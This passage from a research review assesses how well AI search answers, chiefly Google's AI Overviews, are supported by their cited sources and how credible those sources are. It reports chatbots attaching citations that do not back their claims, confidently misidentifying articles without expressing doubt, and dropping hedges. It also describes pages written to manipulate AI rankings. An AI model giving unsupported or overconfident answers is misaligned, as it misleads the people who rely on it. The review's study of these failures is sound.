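The other gap is in information that changes by the hour. Only 48.2% of claims in the Climate category were supported, because most of its queries were for weather forecasts. Google takes temperatures and wind speeds from live data feeds, but the crawler often read the cited pages hours or days later, when the numbers had changed. Questions about school closures had the same problem. Only 128 of the overviews were about climate, so excluding them would probably lower the overall failure rate by less than a percentage point.

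Support was highest for health (94.8% of claims) and politics (93.7%). The health figure comes from only 74 overviews on topics trending that spring, so it may not hold for questions about uncommon symptoms.

### Oumi's test for the New York Times

In April 2026 the New York Times reported a test of AI Overviews that measured whether the answers were accurate as well as whether the cited pages supported them. Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, ran the test at the newspaper's request. The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions with known answers. Oumi ran them in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote the answers to the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3.

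The Times article, which also appeared as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. A reader could have caught some of the errors by opening a link. One overview stated incorrectly that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entering the Classical Music Hall of Fame, and linked to the organisation's own site, which lists him. Another gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but it opened in May 1986. One of its three sources gave no date, another was inexact, and the third, a Wikipedia page, gave both years.

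These accuracy figures cover only the fact each question was about. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an overview that gave the correct age at death for former baseball player Dick Drago but the wrong date of death. If the question was about his age, that answer would count as accurate.

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), published on Oumi's own website, describes the test. The software took a screenshot of each overview, converted it to text, and collected the passages that Google's links pointed to. Oumi used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether the overview had answered the question correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the passages supported each claim. Oumi could assess support for 1,609 of the February overviews, which contained 4,876 claims, or about three each.

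The passages supported 67% of the claims. Of the overviews, 39% gave the right answer and had support for every claim. Another 52% gave the right answer but contained at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were wrong. Webb calls only the 39% "trustworthy", which leaves 61% untrustworthy, not the 50% in his headline. He also describes every unsupported claim as hallucinated, but a claim missing from the linked passage may still appear elsewhere on the cited page.

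The most widely repeated result was that support worsened while accuracy improved. According to the Miami Herald version of the article, 37% of correct answers were "ungrounded" in October and 56% in February, meaning that the linked websites did not fully support them. Search Engine Land and The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* repeat this. Webb, however, describes the percentages as shares of all answers, right or wrong, to 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews and citations in both rounds.

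| Result for the same 158 questions | October 2025, Gemini 2 | February 2026, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 11% | 6% |
| Right, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Right, with at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |

As a share of correct answers, the figure rose from about 42% to about 60%, so the press slightly understated both numbers. The more serious problem is that the 158 questions that worked in both rounds are less than 4% of the benchmark and may not be typical of the rest. Still, a change of 19 percentage points is too large to be due to chance alone. Webb suggests that newer models trained to reason may hallucinate more. Longer answers could have the same effect, since more claims mean more chances for an unsupported one.

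### Google's objections

Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes". *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) includes Google's fuller reply. Google objected that Oumi had used one AI model to grade another, that SimpleQA is an old benchmark full of errors, and that its questions do not resemble what people search for.

The objection that SimpleQA contains errors applies only to the accuracy figures, because checking whether a page supports an answer does not require a correct answer key. Google prefers a version of the benchmark that its own staff corrected, which has about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. If the same is true of overviews, the errors would change the 91% accuracy figure only slightly.

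Webb also defends using an AI judge, which he says is standard practice throughout the field, including at Google. Oumi's staff checked a small sample by hand, including 25 accurate overviews, and found an error rate of about 3% in one direction and none in the other. This check was much less thorough than the one by Xu and colleagues. Oumi had not released HallOumi++ when the post appeared, so outsiders could not test it.

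Google's best objection is that the questions are unusual. According to Ortiz, each SimpleQA question had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 give a false answer. Each also needed a single answer that would not change over time. Questions chosen this way should produce more errors than ordinary searches do. Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the objection was "somewhat valid", but he defended testing by outsiders and approved of Oumi's use of the ordinary search page.

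For the same reason, the error rate should not be multiplied by Google's total traffic, as the Times did when it reported tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would produce 51 million wrong answers, but only if every search brought up an overview. If overviews appeared as rarely as they did for the trending queries studied by Xu and colleagues, the total would be about 7 million. Both totals also assume that everyday questions are as hard as SimpleQA's.

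Oumi has a commercial interest in finding that AI Overviews need checking, because such a finding helps to sell tools for checking them. Webb uses the post to advertise the company's platform and free credits, and tells readers that they can build a model like HallOumi on the platform. This does not make the measurements wrong, and Google has an obvious interest in the opposite result, but Oumi's interest is a reason to give more weight to the study by Xu and colleagues, who published their prompts, code and data.

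### Citations from ten other models

The studies of AI Overviews cover one product. In a larger test of chatbots, *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity on 11,200 questions from 28 expert communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. It scored 761,495 citations from 1 to 5 for how faithfully the sentence reflected the page it cited, and counted a score of 1 or 2 as a failure.

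Overall, 30.6% of citations failed. The failure rate ranged from 12.3% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model, and was 42.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Few citations supported a sentence only partly. Larger models were rarely much better than smaller ones from the same company. However, Perplexity's reasoning model failed on 18.0% of citations, compared with 34.1% for its ordinary model, and cited half as many pages.

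Citation quality did not always match answer quality. Asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and every citation supported the claim it was attached to. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and between 80% and 100% of their citations did not support the claims. A reader would have had to open the links to tell these answers apart.

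A small OpenAI model scored the citations, and it agreed well with human annotators on a sample of 200. The researchers could retrieve only 58% of the distinct pages cited, and forums were especially likely to block them. They describe their failure rates as lower bounds because forums are often poor sources. The rates may be lower bounds for source quality, but there is no obvious reason why a model would misreport a forum post more often than a government page.

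### Why the results differ

| Study | What the researchers checked | What they compared it with | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Sentences from four systems | The pages cited for that sentence | 51.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | Claims in AI Overviews | The full text of all cited pages they could read | 89.0% |
| Webb, for Oumi | Claims in AI Overviews | The passages that Google's links pointed to | 67% |
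| Seo and colleagues | Citations from ten models | The text of the one page cited | 69.4% |

The gap between 89% and 67% is the most puzzling, since both figures describe AI Overviews in early 2026. Differences in the questions probably explain part of it. A trending search is usually about something dozens of news sites have just covered, so Google has plenty of pages that state the facts plainly. For an obscure SimpleQA question, there may be only one or two such pages.

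The result also depends on how much of each source the evaluator reads. Suppose Google cites a paragraph about Bob Marley's museum for a claim about its opening date, but the date is two paragraphs further down. Xu and colleagues would find the date and count the claim as supported, while Oumi would check only the linked paragraph and count it as unsupported. Webb acknowledges that Google may draw on text outside the linked passages. His figure is closer to what a reader finds after following a link and reading only the highlighted words. The figure from Xu and colleagues is closer to what someone finds after reading every source in full, which few readers will do for an overview with eight sources.

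Each of these differences would lower Oumi's result. Someone would have to run both methods on the same overviews to learn how much each one contributes.

The two studies' results are much closer when the unit is the whole answer, but the similarity is misleading because the answers differed in length. Xu and colleagues found that 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim, and Oumi found that 39% were both fully supported and correct. The answers averaged about thirteen claims in Xu's study and about three in Oumi's. A long answer with 89% of its claims supported can easily contain one unsupported claim, and so can a short answer with 67% supported.

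Neither study describes the overviews people see now. Google launched Gemini 3.5 in May 2026, and Google Search moved to Gemini 4 Hydrogen in November, according to a headline published alongside Crowe's *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (2026).

### How unsupported claims add up within an answer

A reader of an overview sees a whole answer, so the share of answers with at least one failure may matter more than the share of claims. The two can be far apart. The median overview in the study by Xu and colleagues had 12 claims. If each had an 89% chance of support, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 were supported would be

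0.89¹² ≈ 0.25

so only about a quarter of such answers would be free of unsupported claims. The observed share, 41.9%, is much higher. This suggests that failures cluster, with many overviews containing none and a few containing several.

Variation in length explains part of the difference. Overviews contain between 0 and 64 claims, and short ones are much more likely to be fully supported. If half had 4 claims and half had 20, the average would still be 12. Full support would then occur in 63% of the shorter overviews and 10% of the longer ones, or 36% overall, without any clustering.

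The worst overviews are better evidence that unsupported claims cluster. In 205 of the 7,491 overviews, or one in 37, fewer than half the claims had support. If claims failed independently, that would happen to a 12-claim overview about once in 10,000 times. Very short overviews will account for some of the 205, but probably not most, since the median overview has 12 claims. But some of the clustering may come from how the claims were checked. If a cited weather page has changed, nearly every number in the forecast fails at once, and an overview based mainly on videos loses most of its evidence when the researchers can't read them.

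Chatbots show a similar pattern. Seo and colleagues found that 13.1% of Claude Sonnet's citations failed and that its answers averaged 12.7 citations. If failures were independent, about 83% of answers would have at least one bad citation, but 62.9% did. Variation in length again explains part of the difference.

If failures cluster, a reader who finds that a cited page doesn't contain the stated fact has reason to doubt the rest of that answer. A successful check is less informative about the other claims, because most claims pass even in answers that contain a failure.

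### Finding the article behind a quotation

An earlier test started with the source, whereas all the studies above start with an answer and look for its support. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave eight generative search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked them to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers then checked by hand whether the article, publisher and address were right.

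AI search tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly in the Columbia Journalism Review's March 2025 study, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Perplexity was wrong for 37% of its excerpts and Grok 3 for 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers and never declined to answer. Only Microsoft's Copilot declined more often than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free ones, but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

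Many links did not work. Grok 3 cited an address that led to an error page in 154 of its 200 answers. Other links went to a copy of the article on a site such as Yahoo News instead of the original. Agreements between publishers and AI companies did not guarantee better results. The *San Francisco Chronicle* lets OpenAI's search crawler read its pages and belongs to a group that has a partnership with OpenAI, yet ChatGPT identified only one of the ten excerpts from the newspaper.

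The test does not show that AI search gets most things wrong, though it is often cited as evidence of that. It asked chatbots to trace quotations, which few people use them for. Some of the publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, so a tool may have been unable to read the article, though it could still have indicated that it had not found it. The comparison also favors ordinary search, because the researchers chose only excerpts for which Google listed the original among its first three results, which guaranteed that ranked search would succeed. They also ran each query only once, and they note that a second run would probably have given different answers.

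Later studies have tested related tasks on newer models. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), at McGill University, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok about 2,267 Canadian news events. The models linked to Canadian news sites but rarely named the newsroom in their answers. Broken links seem to have become less common. Seo and colleagues found that 2.1% to 15.5% of citations, depending on the model, led to pages that no longer existed or could not be reached. Two of their ten models came from xAI, the company behind Grok. But it was easier to find sources for their questions than for an isolated quotation, so the improvement since Grok 3's 154 dead links may be smaller than it looks.

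## Are the sources behind the answers better than those in ranked results?

A cited page can support a claim and still be unreliable, as *The Onion*'s advice to eat rocks showed. Researchers can't read and judge tens of thousands of pages, so they usually look up each website in a list of credibility ratings. Two large studies of AI Overviews did this in 2026. One found the cited sites more credible than those in the ranked results, and the other found them less credible.

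### What a source credibility score measures

The ratings begin with people who examine news sites. NewsGuard, a company that sells such ratings, applies nine criteria, including whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and keeps news apart from opinion. A site that scores below 60 out of 100 counts as unreliable, according to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) covers more than 9,200 media sources. Its rating for factual reporting is based 40% on failed fact checks, 25% on quality of sourcing, 25% on transparency and 10% on one-sidedness, according to *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026).

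Every rater has its own scale and gaps, so Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared several lists in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*. They found that the lists largely agree, which makes it reasonable to merge expert and crowd ratings into one score per site. The score, called PC1 for "first principal component", captures as much as possible of what the ratings have in common. It runs from 0 to 1 and covers 11,520 domains. Reuters scores 1.000, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Some of the paper's authors worked at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, but they published the score before AI Overviews existed.

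Source credibility scores rate whole websites, but readers rely on individual pages. A hospital's Facebook post about vaccine opening hours and a Facebook hoax about the same vaccine both score 0.407. PC1 has only a few entries for parts of a site, such as Facebook's own news section, which scores 0.833. The score also reflects a site's record in news, which is weak evidence of how reliable it is on lawn weeds.

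Many sites have no score. PC1, for example, omits the NFL's website, an obvious place to check the timetable of its draft. Xu and colleagues used PC1 to rate the sources of the overviews they had collected in spring 2026, and could score 60.4% of the cited links and 48.6% of the links on the first page of results. Aral and colleagues used MBFC and could match only 18.7% of the domains behind AI Overviews and 20.8% of those in ranked results. Both studies leave the unscored sites out of their averages. Even a high average does not ensure that the sources support the claims in the text.

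### How far the sources overlap

AI Overviews often cite sites that are not among the top results listed below them, so their sources can be better or worse than those results.

| Study | Part of the ranked results | Share of overview domains found there |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | First 5 links | 31.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | First 10 links | 48.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | Whole first page | 70.2% |
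| Kirsten and colleagues | First 10 results | 47% |
| Kirsten and colleagues | First 100 results | 73% |

In Xu and colleagues' data, 29.8% of the cited domains were absent from the first page, and in Kirsten and colleagues' data, 27% were outside even the top 100. The two studies' top-ten figures differ by only a percentage point, although they used very different queries about half a year apart.

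The overlap is smaller for individual pages than for domains, because an overview and a ranked list may both cite Wikipedia but link to different articles. More than 40% of the pages behind the overviews that Kirsten and colleagues collected were not among the first 100 results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* also compares pages, using Jaccard similarity:

similarity = pages in both lists ÷ pages in either list

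Similarity ranges from 0, for lists with no sources in common, to 1, for identical lists. The average similarity was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ranked results, 0.16 between Gemini and ranked results, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. Each system returned about nine sources per query, so a similarity of 0.18 means two lists shared roughly three sources. The two generative systems had the least in common, even though Google builds AI Overviews on a version of Gemini.

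Low overlap with Google's ranked results does not mean a generative system's sources are bad, since Bing's ranked results overlapped with Google's even less. Rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to agreement near the top of the lists, was 0.14 between Google's and Bing's results on a sample of 100 queries. On the full set of queries, it was 0.23 between Google's results and AI Overviews and 0.21 between Google's results and Gemini.

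### Which sites gain and which lose

Most of the evidence suggests that generative search draws on somewhat less popular sites than ranked search does. Kirsten and colleagues found that 38% of the domains in ranked results were among the 1,000 most visited, compared with 34% in AI Overviews. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* found a gap of only 1.3 percentage points across all sources, but a much wider one for the first source. That source came from one of the 1,000 most popular sites for 52.7% of queries in ranked results, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini.

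The answer depends partly on which products are compared. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) compared six generative systems with Google and Bing and found that the two groups shared only 38% of domains. The median site in Google's results was the 746th most popular on the web, and in ChatGPT's it was the 713th. Bing's median site ranked 2,412th, making it less popular than those of ChatGPT, Perplexity (1,362nd) and AI Mode (1,809th). Copilot and Gemini had the least popular sites, with medians beyond 3,800th.

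Popularity is a poor measure of credibility, as Facebook's score shows. More worryingly, AI Overviews and Gemini were both significantly less likely than ranked search to cite government and educational institutions, though they were not significantly more likely to cite sites with security threats. AI Overviews also cited Google's own sites, including YouTube, more often than ranked results did.

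Some good sources are missing from Gemini's answers because their owners have told Google not to use their pages to train Gemini or as sources for its answers. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* lists 21 popular publishers that appeared repeatedly in both ranked results and AI Overviews but never in Gemini's citations. They include Reuters, the BBC, the *New York Times* and *Nature*, and all of them had blocked Google's AI crawler. A reader who asks Gemini about a medical finding isn't told that *Nature* was unavailable. The block does not apply to ordinary search, so AI Overviews can still use these sites, but they also cited sites with the block less often than ranked search did.

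### The whole first page or only the first link

Xu and colleagues scored 36,895 links cited in AI Overviews and 117,390 links on the same results pages. The cited links averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the first-page links. The cited links averaged higher in all 19 topics, and the difference was statistically significant in 16.

Few people read a whole results page, however. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison query by query, using only the links near the top.

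| Part of the first page | AI Overview sources | Ranked links | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 | −0.037 |
| First 3 links | 0.736 | 0.753 | −0.017 |
| First 5 links | 0.734 | 0.740 | −0.006 |
| First 10 links | 0.730 | 0.696 | +0.034 |
| All links | 0.728 | 0.618 | +0.110 |
| All links, weight halving with each rank | 0.728 | 0.744 | −0.016 |

The overview column changes slightly from row to row because each comparison could include only queries with a scored link on both sides.

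A small invented example shows how the winner can change when nothing about the pages does. Suppose that three ranked links score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their plain average is 0.60. If each link counts half as much as the one above it, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the average becomes

(1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.3) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 0.73

An overview whose sources average 0.65 scores higher than the list on the first calculation and lower on the second. The first calculation is closer to the experience of someone who picks links at random from the page, and the second is closer to that of someone who usually opens the top link.

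Even the weighted version isn't quite fair, because it compares the top of the ranked list with all of the overview's citations. An overview also shows some sources more prominently than others, and on some screens only the first three are visible. Comparing the first citation with the first link would be fairer. The popularity figures give some reason to expect the ranked link to do well in that comparison.

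The first page as a whole scores so low mainly because Google includes so many links to Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and other platforms where anyone can post. Pages in this data had about 32 links each, far more than the traditional ten, and 49.9% of those links led to such platforms, compared with 14.2% of the overviews' citations. The gap was widest in science, where the platforms accounted for 56.2% of first-page links and 15.3% of citations, and narrowest in health, where they accounted for 26.7% and 10.7%.

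One check in the study supports this explanation. The researchers repeated the comparison using only sites that also appear in a smaller set of ratings by Jana Lasser, who helped develop PC1, and her colleagues. On those sites, the average PC1 score of the first-page links rose to 0.827, so the restriction must have removed many low-scoring links, probably from social platforms. The overviews' average was 0.835, only 0.008 higher. It seems that AI Overviews score higher on average mostly because they include fewer links to social media, and that among established news sites their sources are about as good as those in ranked search.

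### Why Aral and colleagues found the opposite

Aral and colleagues ran 11,372 queries from up to 243 countries in 2024 and 2025 and collected about 2.8 million results. Compared with ranked results, AI Overviews cited significantly fewer high-credibility sites and significantly more low-credibility ones. The overviews also favoured the 1,000 busiest sites, which conflicts with the findings on popularity above.

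Xu and colleagues suggest that the choice of ratings explains the conflict over credibility. MBFC sorts sites into a few broad classes, whereas PC1 can separate a careful newspaper from a careless one in the same class. But they then tested their own data with MBFC's factuality ratings, and the gap still favoured AI Overviews, by 0.106. The explanation fails, at least in its simple form. (A fourth measure, which estimates reliability from the links between news sites, showed no significant difference either way.)

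How the researchers grouped the ratings may matter more. MBFC has three credibility classes, and Aral and colleagues merged the medium and low ones into a single "low credibility" group. The medium class contains sites that are inconsistent in their accuracy or not open enough about themselves, and the low class contains sites that promote conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Replacing a highly rated newspaper with a medium-rated site in an overview would therefore raise the "low credibility" share as much as replacing it with a conspiracy site.

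*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* also counts sources rated medium and low together, and gives an idea of what such a group contains. The researchers asked Google what each member of the US Congress and each runner-up at the last election was known for. They used MBFC ratings, which covered about half of the sources.

| System | Medium or low credibility | Of which low |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked results | 10.6% | 0.2% |
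| AI Overviews | 11.4% | 0.5% |
| Gemini | 15.0% | 0.6% |

The direction agrees with Aral's result, but AI Overviews and ranked results differ by less than one percentage point, and nearly all of the questionable sources were medium. If the gap in Aral's data is similar, it would be real but hardly alarming. Its statistical significance doesn't show that it is large, because with millions of results even a tiny difference can be significant, particularly when the same query is counted once for each of many countries.

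The two studies probably also meant different things by ranked results. Aral and colleagues collected theirs through SerpApi, a commercial service that returns Google's results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* used the same service and got about nine ranked results per query, so Xu's 32 links per page must include many from other parts of the page. Ranked search would look better in a comparison with fewer social media links. This would shrink the disagreement considerably but can't fully explain it, because overviews still did slightly better than the first ten links in Xu's data.

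The queries differed as well. Xu's were trending searches, and half were about sport, for which Google shows many social media posts. About two-thirds of Aral's were phrased as questions, and most came from older research collections of queries to Google, Bing and the question site Quora. Finally, Google may have improved its choice of sources. Aral's last data are from November 2025, and Google moved AI Overviews to a newer Gemini model before Xu's team began in March 2026. To settle this, a study would need to run one set of queries at one time and score the results in both ways.

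The sources in AI Overviews are clearly more credible than the full page of ranked links and about as credible as the first few, so the present evidence does not support calling them generally better or worse than ranked results. Both studies describe only the sources that an overview displays. Aral and colleagues found that overviews showed references 92% of the time on most topics but only 50% of the time on Covid, so half of the Covid overviews had no sources to score.

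### AI-generated pages among the sources

A source's credibility score can't show whether a language model wrote the page. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked four chatbots 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The chatbots cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could run the text of 19,154 of them through Pangram, a detector of AI-generated text. They estimate that about 16% of cited pages are AI-generated.

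Copilot had the highest share of AI-generated pages at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. These percentages don't all seem to use the same denominator, but dividing by every page each system cited gives the same order.

The result depends on how often the detector is wrong. Pangram correctly classified 200 human texts from before 2022 and 200 new texts that the researchers had generated with three recent models. In a harder test, it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material, assuming that all the articles really were machine-written. If it missed the same proportion among the cited pages, the true share of AI-written pages would be about 23%. Zero errors in 200 human texts is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%, which could account for at most a tenth of the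 pages it flagged. But the human texts were all several years old, and the test is weaker evidence about pages that a person wrote and then polished with a chatbot. The researchers call their figure a lower bound, which seems fair.

Most of the flagged pages came from obscure sites. The 25 sites that the chatbots cited most often supplied only 2.9% of them. But Allaham and Diakopoulos also found flagged pages on the website of the *Times of India* and on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers, which a site-level score would have passed. Another 28 were on factually.co, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool" and warns that "Accuracy is hard," so in those cases one AI system was citing the output of another. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* reports a similar pattern for its political questions, where Gemini relied more than ranked search did on Grokipedia,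 an encyclopedia written by xAI's language model.

AI-generated text can be accurate, and the audit did not check whether these pages were. But when five pages say the same thing, their agreement is much weaker evidence if language models produced them all from the same material than if five people looked into it separately. Readers of ranked results may face the same problem, but the audit did not measure this.

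### Pages written to influence answers

An average credibility score weights every citation equally, but an answer may depend on just one. In December 2025, an AI Overview named Jake Paul the winner of his boxing match against Anthony Joshua hours before the fight. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* reports that only one of the several sources cited, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, made that claim. The other sources might still have given the overview a respectable average score.

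That post was a joke and may not have been aimed at Google, but other pages are written to influence search results or AI answers. Companies have long paid for search engine optimisation, which tries to raise a page in ranked results. They now also pay for generative engine optimisation (GEO), which tries to get a page cited or its product recommended in synthesised answers. Some of this is harmless, such as stating clearly what a product does. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention a less innocent form, in which brands publish AI-generated lists of the "best" products and put themselves first. Someone who opens such a list may notice whose website it is on, but a synthesised answer can present the recommendation in the same neutral tone as everything else.

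Xia, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *GroundedGEO*, tested whether language models reward pages for claims that have nothing behind them. They took 50 shopping queries and gave a model five products to rank for each. Four descriptions stayed fixed. The fifth came in several versions, one plain and the others with extra detail of similar length. In some versions records or buyers' reviews backed the extra detail, in some nothing did, and in some it was irrelevant to the buyer's decision. The researchers measured how far each version moved the product from the place its plain description had earned:

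rank gain = (place with plain text − place with altered text) ÷ 4

A product that rose from last place to first would score 1. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, unsupported detail brought an average gain of 0.065 to 0.092, depending on the kind of claim, or between a quarter and just over a third of a place. Supported detail brought no significant gain. The effect of unsupported detail was weak in a second model, MiMo-v2.5, and absent in a third, GLM-5.3-Flash. A fourth model, which scored each product separately, put the plain version in the top three 84% of the time and the version with unsupported detail only 65% of the time, so the extra claims seem to have hurt the product's ranking there.

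These results don't show that invented claims reliably win, and none of the tests involved a live search product. The paper's more general point doesn't depend on the size of the effect. Suppose two lamp listings have exactly the same words, including a claim about a safety certificate, but one maker has the certificate and the other made it up. Any system that reads only the text must treat the listings alike, and a careful person who read only the text couldn't tell them apart either, because the difference lies outside it. Xia and colleagues call this the identifiability gap.

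As a remedy, the researchers gave their ranking method a file of records and reviews for each query and lowered a product's score for every relevant claim that the file did not support. When they supplied correct labels for which claims had support, products with unsupported detail ranked in the top three 43% of the time, down from 65%, and honestly described products kept their places. When the researchers then added supporting records to the file without changing the text, the rate returned to 65%.

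In practice, someone or something has to produce those labels. The researchers tried three language models as judges, and all three fell short of the standard set in advance, mostly because they accepted unsupported claims too readily. The best model missed 18% of the unsupported claims and the worst missed 73%. The method can also hurt honest sellers. When the researchers removed the records behind true claims, the method began to push those products down too, so a small firm with a good lamp and little paperwork would look much like one that had invented its certificate.

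### Is ranked search less exposed?

Ranked search has the same basic weakness, since a search engine can't determine from a page's wording whether its claims are true. Deception of this kind is much older than chatbots. Xia and colleagues cite the American company Truly Organic, which altered another firm's organic certificate to pass it off as its own and settled with the US Federal Trade Commission for $1.7 million. Because AI Overviews draw on Google's index and ranking signals, a page that manipulates the ranking may benefit in both the search results and the AI answer.

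An unknown page may still reach readers more easily through a synthesised answer. To reach many readers through ranked search, it has to get near the top, where well-known sites dominate. A generative system may pick it up from far lower, as the 27% of overview domains outside the top 100 suggest, and then present its content above every ranked result. The model selects the page instead of the reader, who may never see its name.

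The lower-ranked pages that Google cites in its answers are usually not bad, however. Xu and colleagues found that cited sources missing from the first page of results had a higher average credibility than those on it, 0.757 against 0.724. Only 3.4% of the missing sources came from social platforms, compared with 18.5% of those on the first page. These averages cover ordinary sources, though, and someone who wants to influence an answer needs to get only one page cited.

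Generative search is also harder to target in one respect, because AI Overviews and Gemini share few sources and each changes its sources between runs more than ranked search does. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* concludes that a page optimised for one system may have no effect in another, and may not even appear in the same system on the next run. A false claim that gets through may therefore reach only some readers, which makes it harder to notice and report.

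The main difference for readers is how much they choose their sources. As its title says, *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* links visits to unreliable sites to navigational searches, in which people look for a particular website. Someone who searches for a conspiracy site by name has chosen that source, whereas someone who asks a chatbot which lamp to buy may get the manufacturer's view of its own lamp without asking for it. Ranked search's preference for well-known sites gives the lamp buyer some protection, but it also hides nearly all unknown sites, including that of a specialist who has tested every lamp on the market.

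## What can be wrong with an answer whose every claim is supported?

An answer can mislead even when it cites credible sites and every claim is supported. Checking each claim against its source doesn't reveal what the answer left out or whether the source is right. In the example below, someone asks a chatbot about an imaginary weedkiller called Verdalin, and the chatbot replies in five sentences.

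| Sentence in the answer | What the sources contain | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| In a university trial, Verdalin killed 80% of dandelions. | It did so on established lawns. On lawns under a year old, it also killed most of the grass. | Omits a condition |
| It is safe for dogs once dry. | A small study suggests that it is probably safe for dogs once dry. | Drops the source's doubt |
| It is the best choice for a small garden. | A newspaper columnist thinks so. | Presents opinion as fact |
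| It keeps weeds away for one to three months. | An independent test found one month. The manufacturer claims three. | Merges sources that disagree |
| Mix 50 ml with each litre of water. | A gardening magazine gives this dose, but the label says 5 ml. | Repeats a source's error |

A checker could find a supporting page for each sentence in the answer, but someone who followed its advice on a new lawn would use ten times the proper dose and probably kill the grass.

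The labels that Xu and colleagues used for AI Overviews would catch some of these problems. The one-to-three-month claim might be labeled Ambiguous and fail, but the claim about dogs would probably be labeled Vague and pass. The labels would miss the danger to new lawns because the answer doesn't mention it.

An answer can also exaggerate a disagreement, which is called false balance. Suppose nine trials found that Verdalin harms earthworms and one found no harm. The sentence "Some trials found harm to earthworms, but another found none" is fully supported, but it leaves out that nearly all the trials found harm. To spot this, a checker has to know how the evidence as a whole divides, which the cited pages may not show.

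### Do answers sound surer than their sources?

In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used software to look for faults of this kind. They took 11,000 real Google searches from around 2018, 1,000 on each of 11 topics, and ran them through GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, once with web search and once without. They also collected Google's AI Overviews and ranked results and, as a further check, answers from Perplexity's search combined with a Grok model. They use the term "answer bubble" for when someone gets one system's account without knowing that another system would have given a different one.

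| Measure | GPT-4o-mini, no search | GPT-4o-mini with search | AI Overviews | Perplexity with Grok | Ranked results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedias and reference sites, share of cited domains | – | 27.3% | 10.3% | 13.1% | 11.0% |
| News sites, share of cited domains | – | 7.2% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Social media and forums, share of cited domains | – | 0.1% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 13.4% |
| Average length in words | 87 | 140 | 83 | 190 | – |
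| Tentative words, share of all words | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.2% | – |

The sources did differ a great deal. For the 100 domains that each system cited most often, the Jaccard similarity was 0.68 between AI Overviews and ranked results, but only about 0.25 between GPT-4o-mini and either of Google's lists. GPT-4o-mini relied on encyclopedias and almost never cited a forum.

The result on hedging is less clear. The researchers counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps", and found 40% fewer per word when GPT-4o-mini searched and 60% fewer in AI Overviews. They conclude that search removes hedges while keeping confident language, and that the answers sound more certain than their sources warrant.

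The figures support a weaker conclusion. Words of certainty such as "always" also became rarer, by about 30% in GPT-4o-mini's answers and by half in AI Overviews. They fell less than tentative words, so the ratio of certain to tentative words rose from 0.39 to 0.49. But GPT-4o-mini wrote longer answers when it searched, and multiplying answer length by the share of tentative words gives about two per answer with or without search. AI Overviews had about one, but a different model wrote them, and Google showed them for only 57.8% of the queries, which may have been the easier ones.

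The larger problem is that the researchers compared hedging in the answers with hedging in other answers, not in the cited pages. A model that has just looked up a date has good reason to leave out "perhaps". Showing that doubt was lost would require finding statements that are tentative in the source but unqualified in the answer. The closest evidence in the study is that pages with more words of certainty and causal explanation matched the answers better than other cited pages did.

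That finding comes from a third part of the study, on how evenly an answer draws on its sources. For 1,100 queries per system, software split the answers into single statements, about 16 in each, and estimated how likely each cited page was to support each statement. A page's average over the statements is its coverage, p. For an answer that cites K pages with a mean coverage of m,

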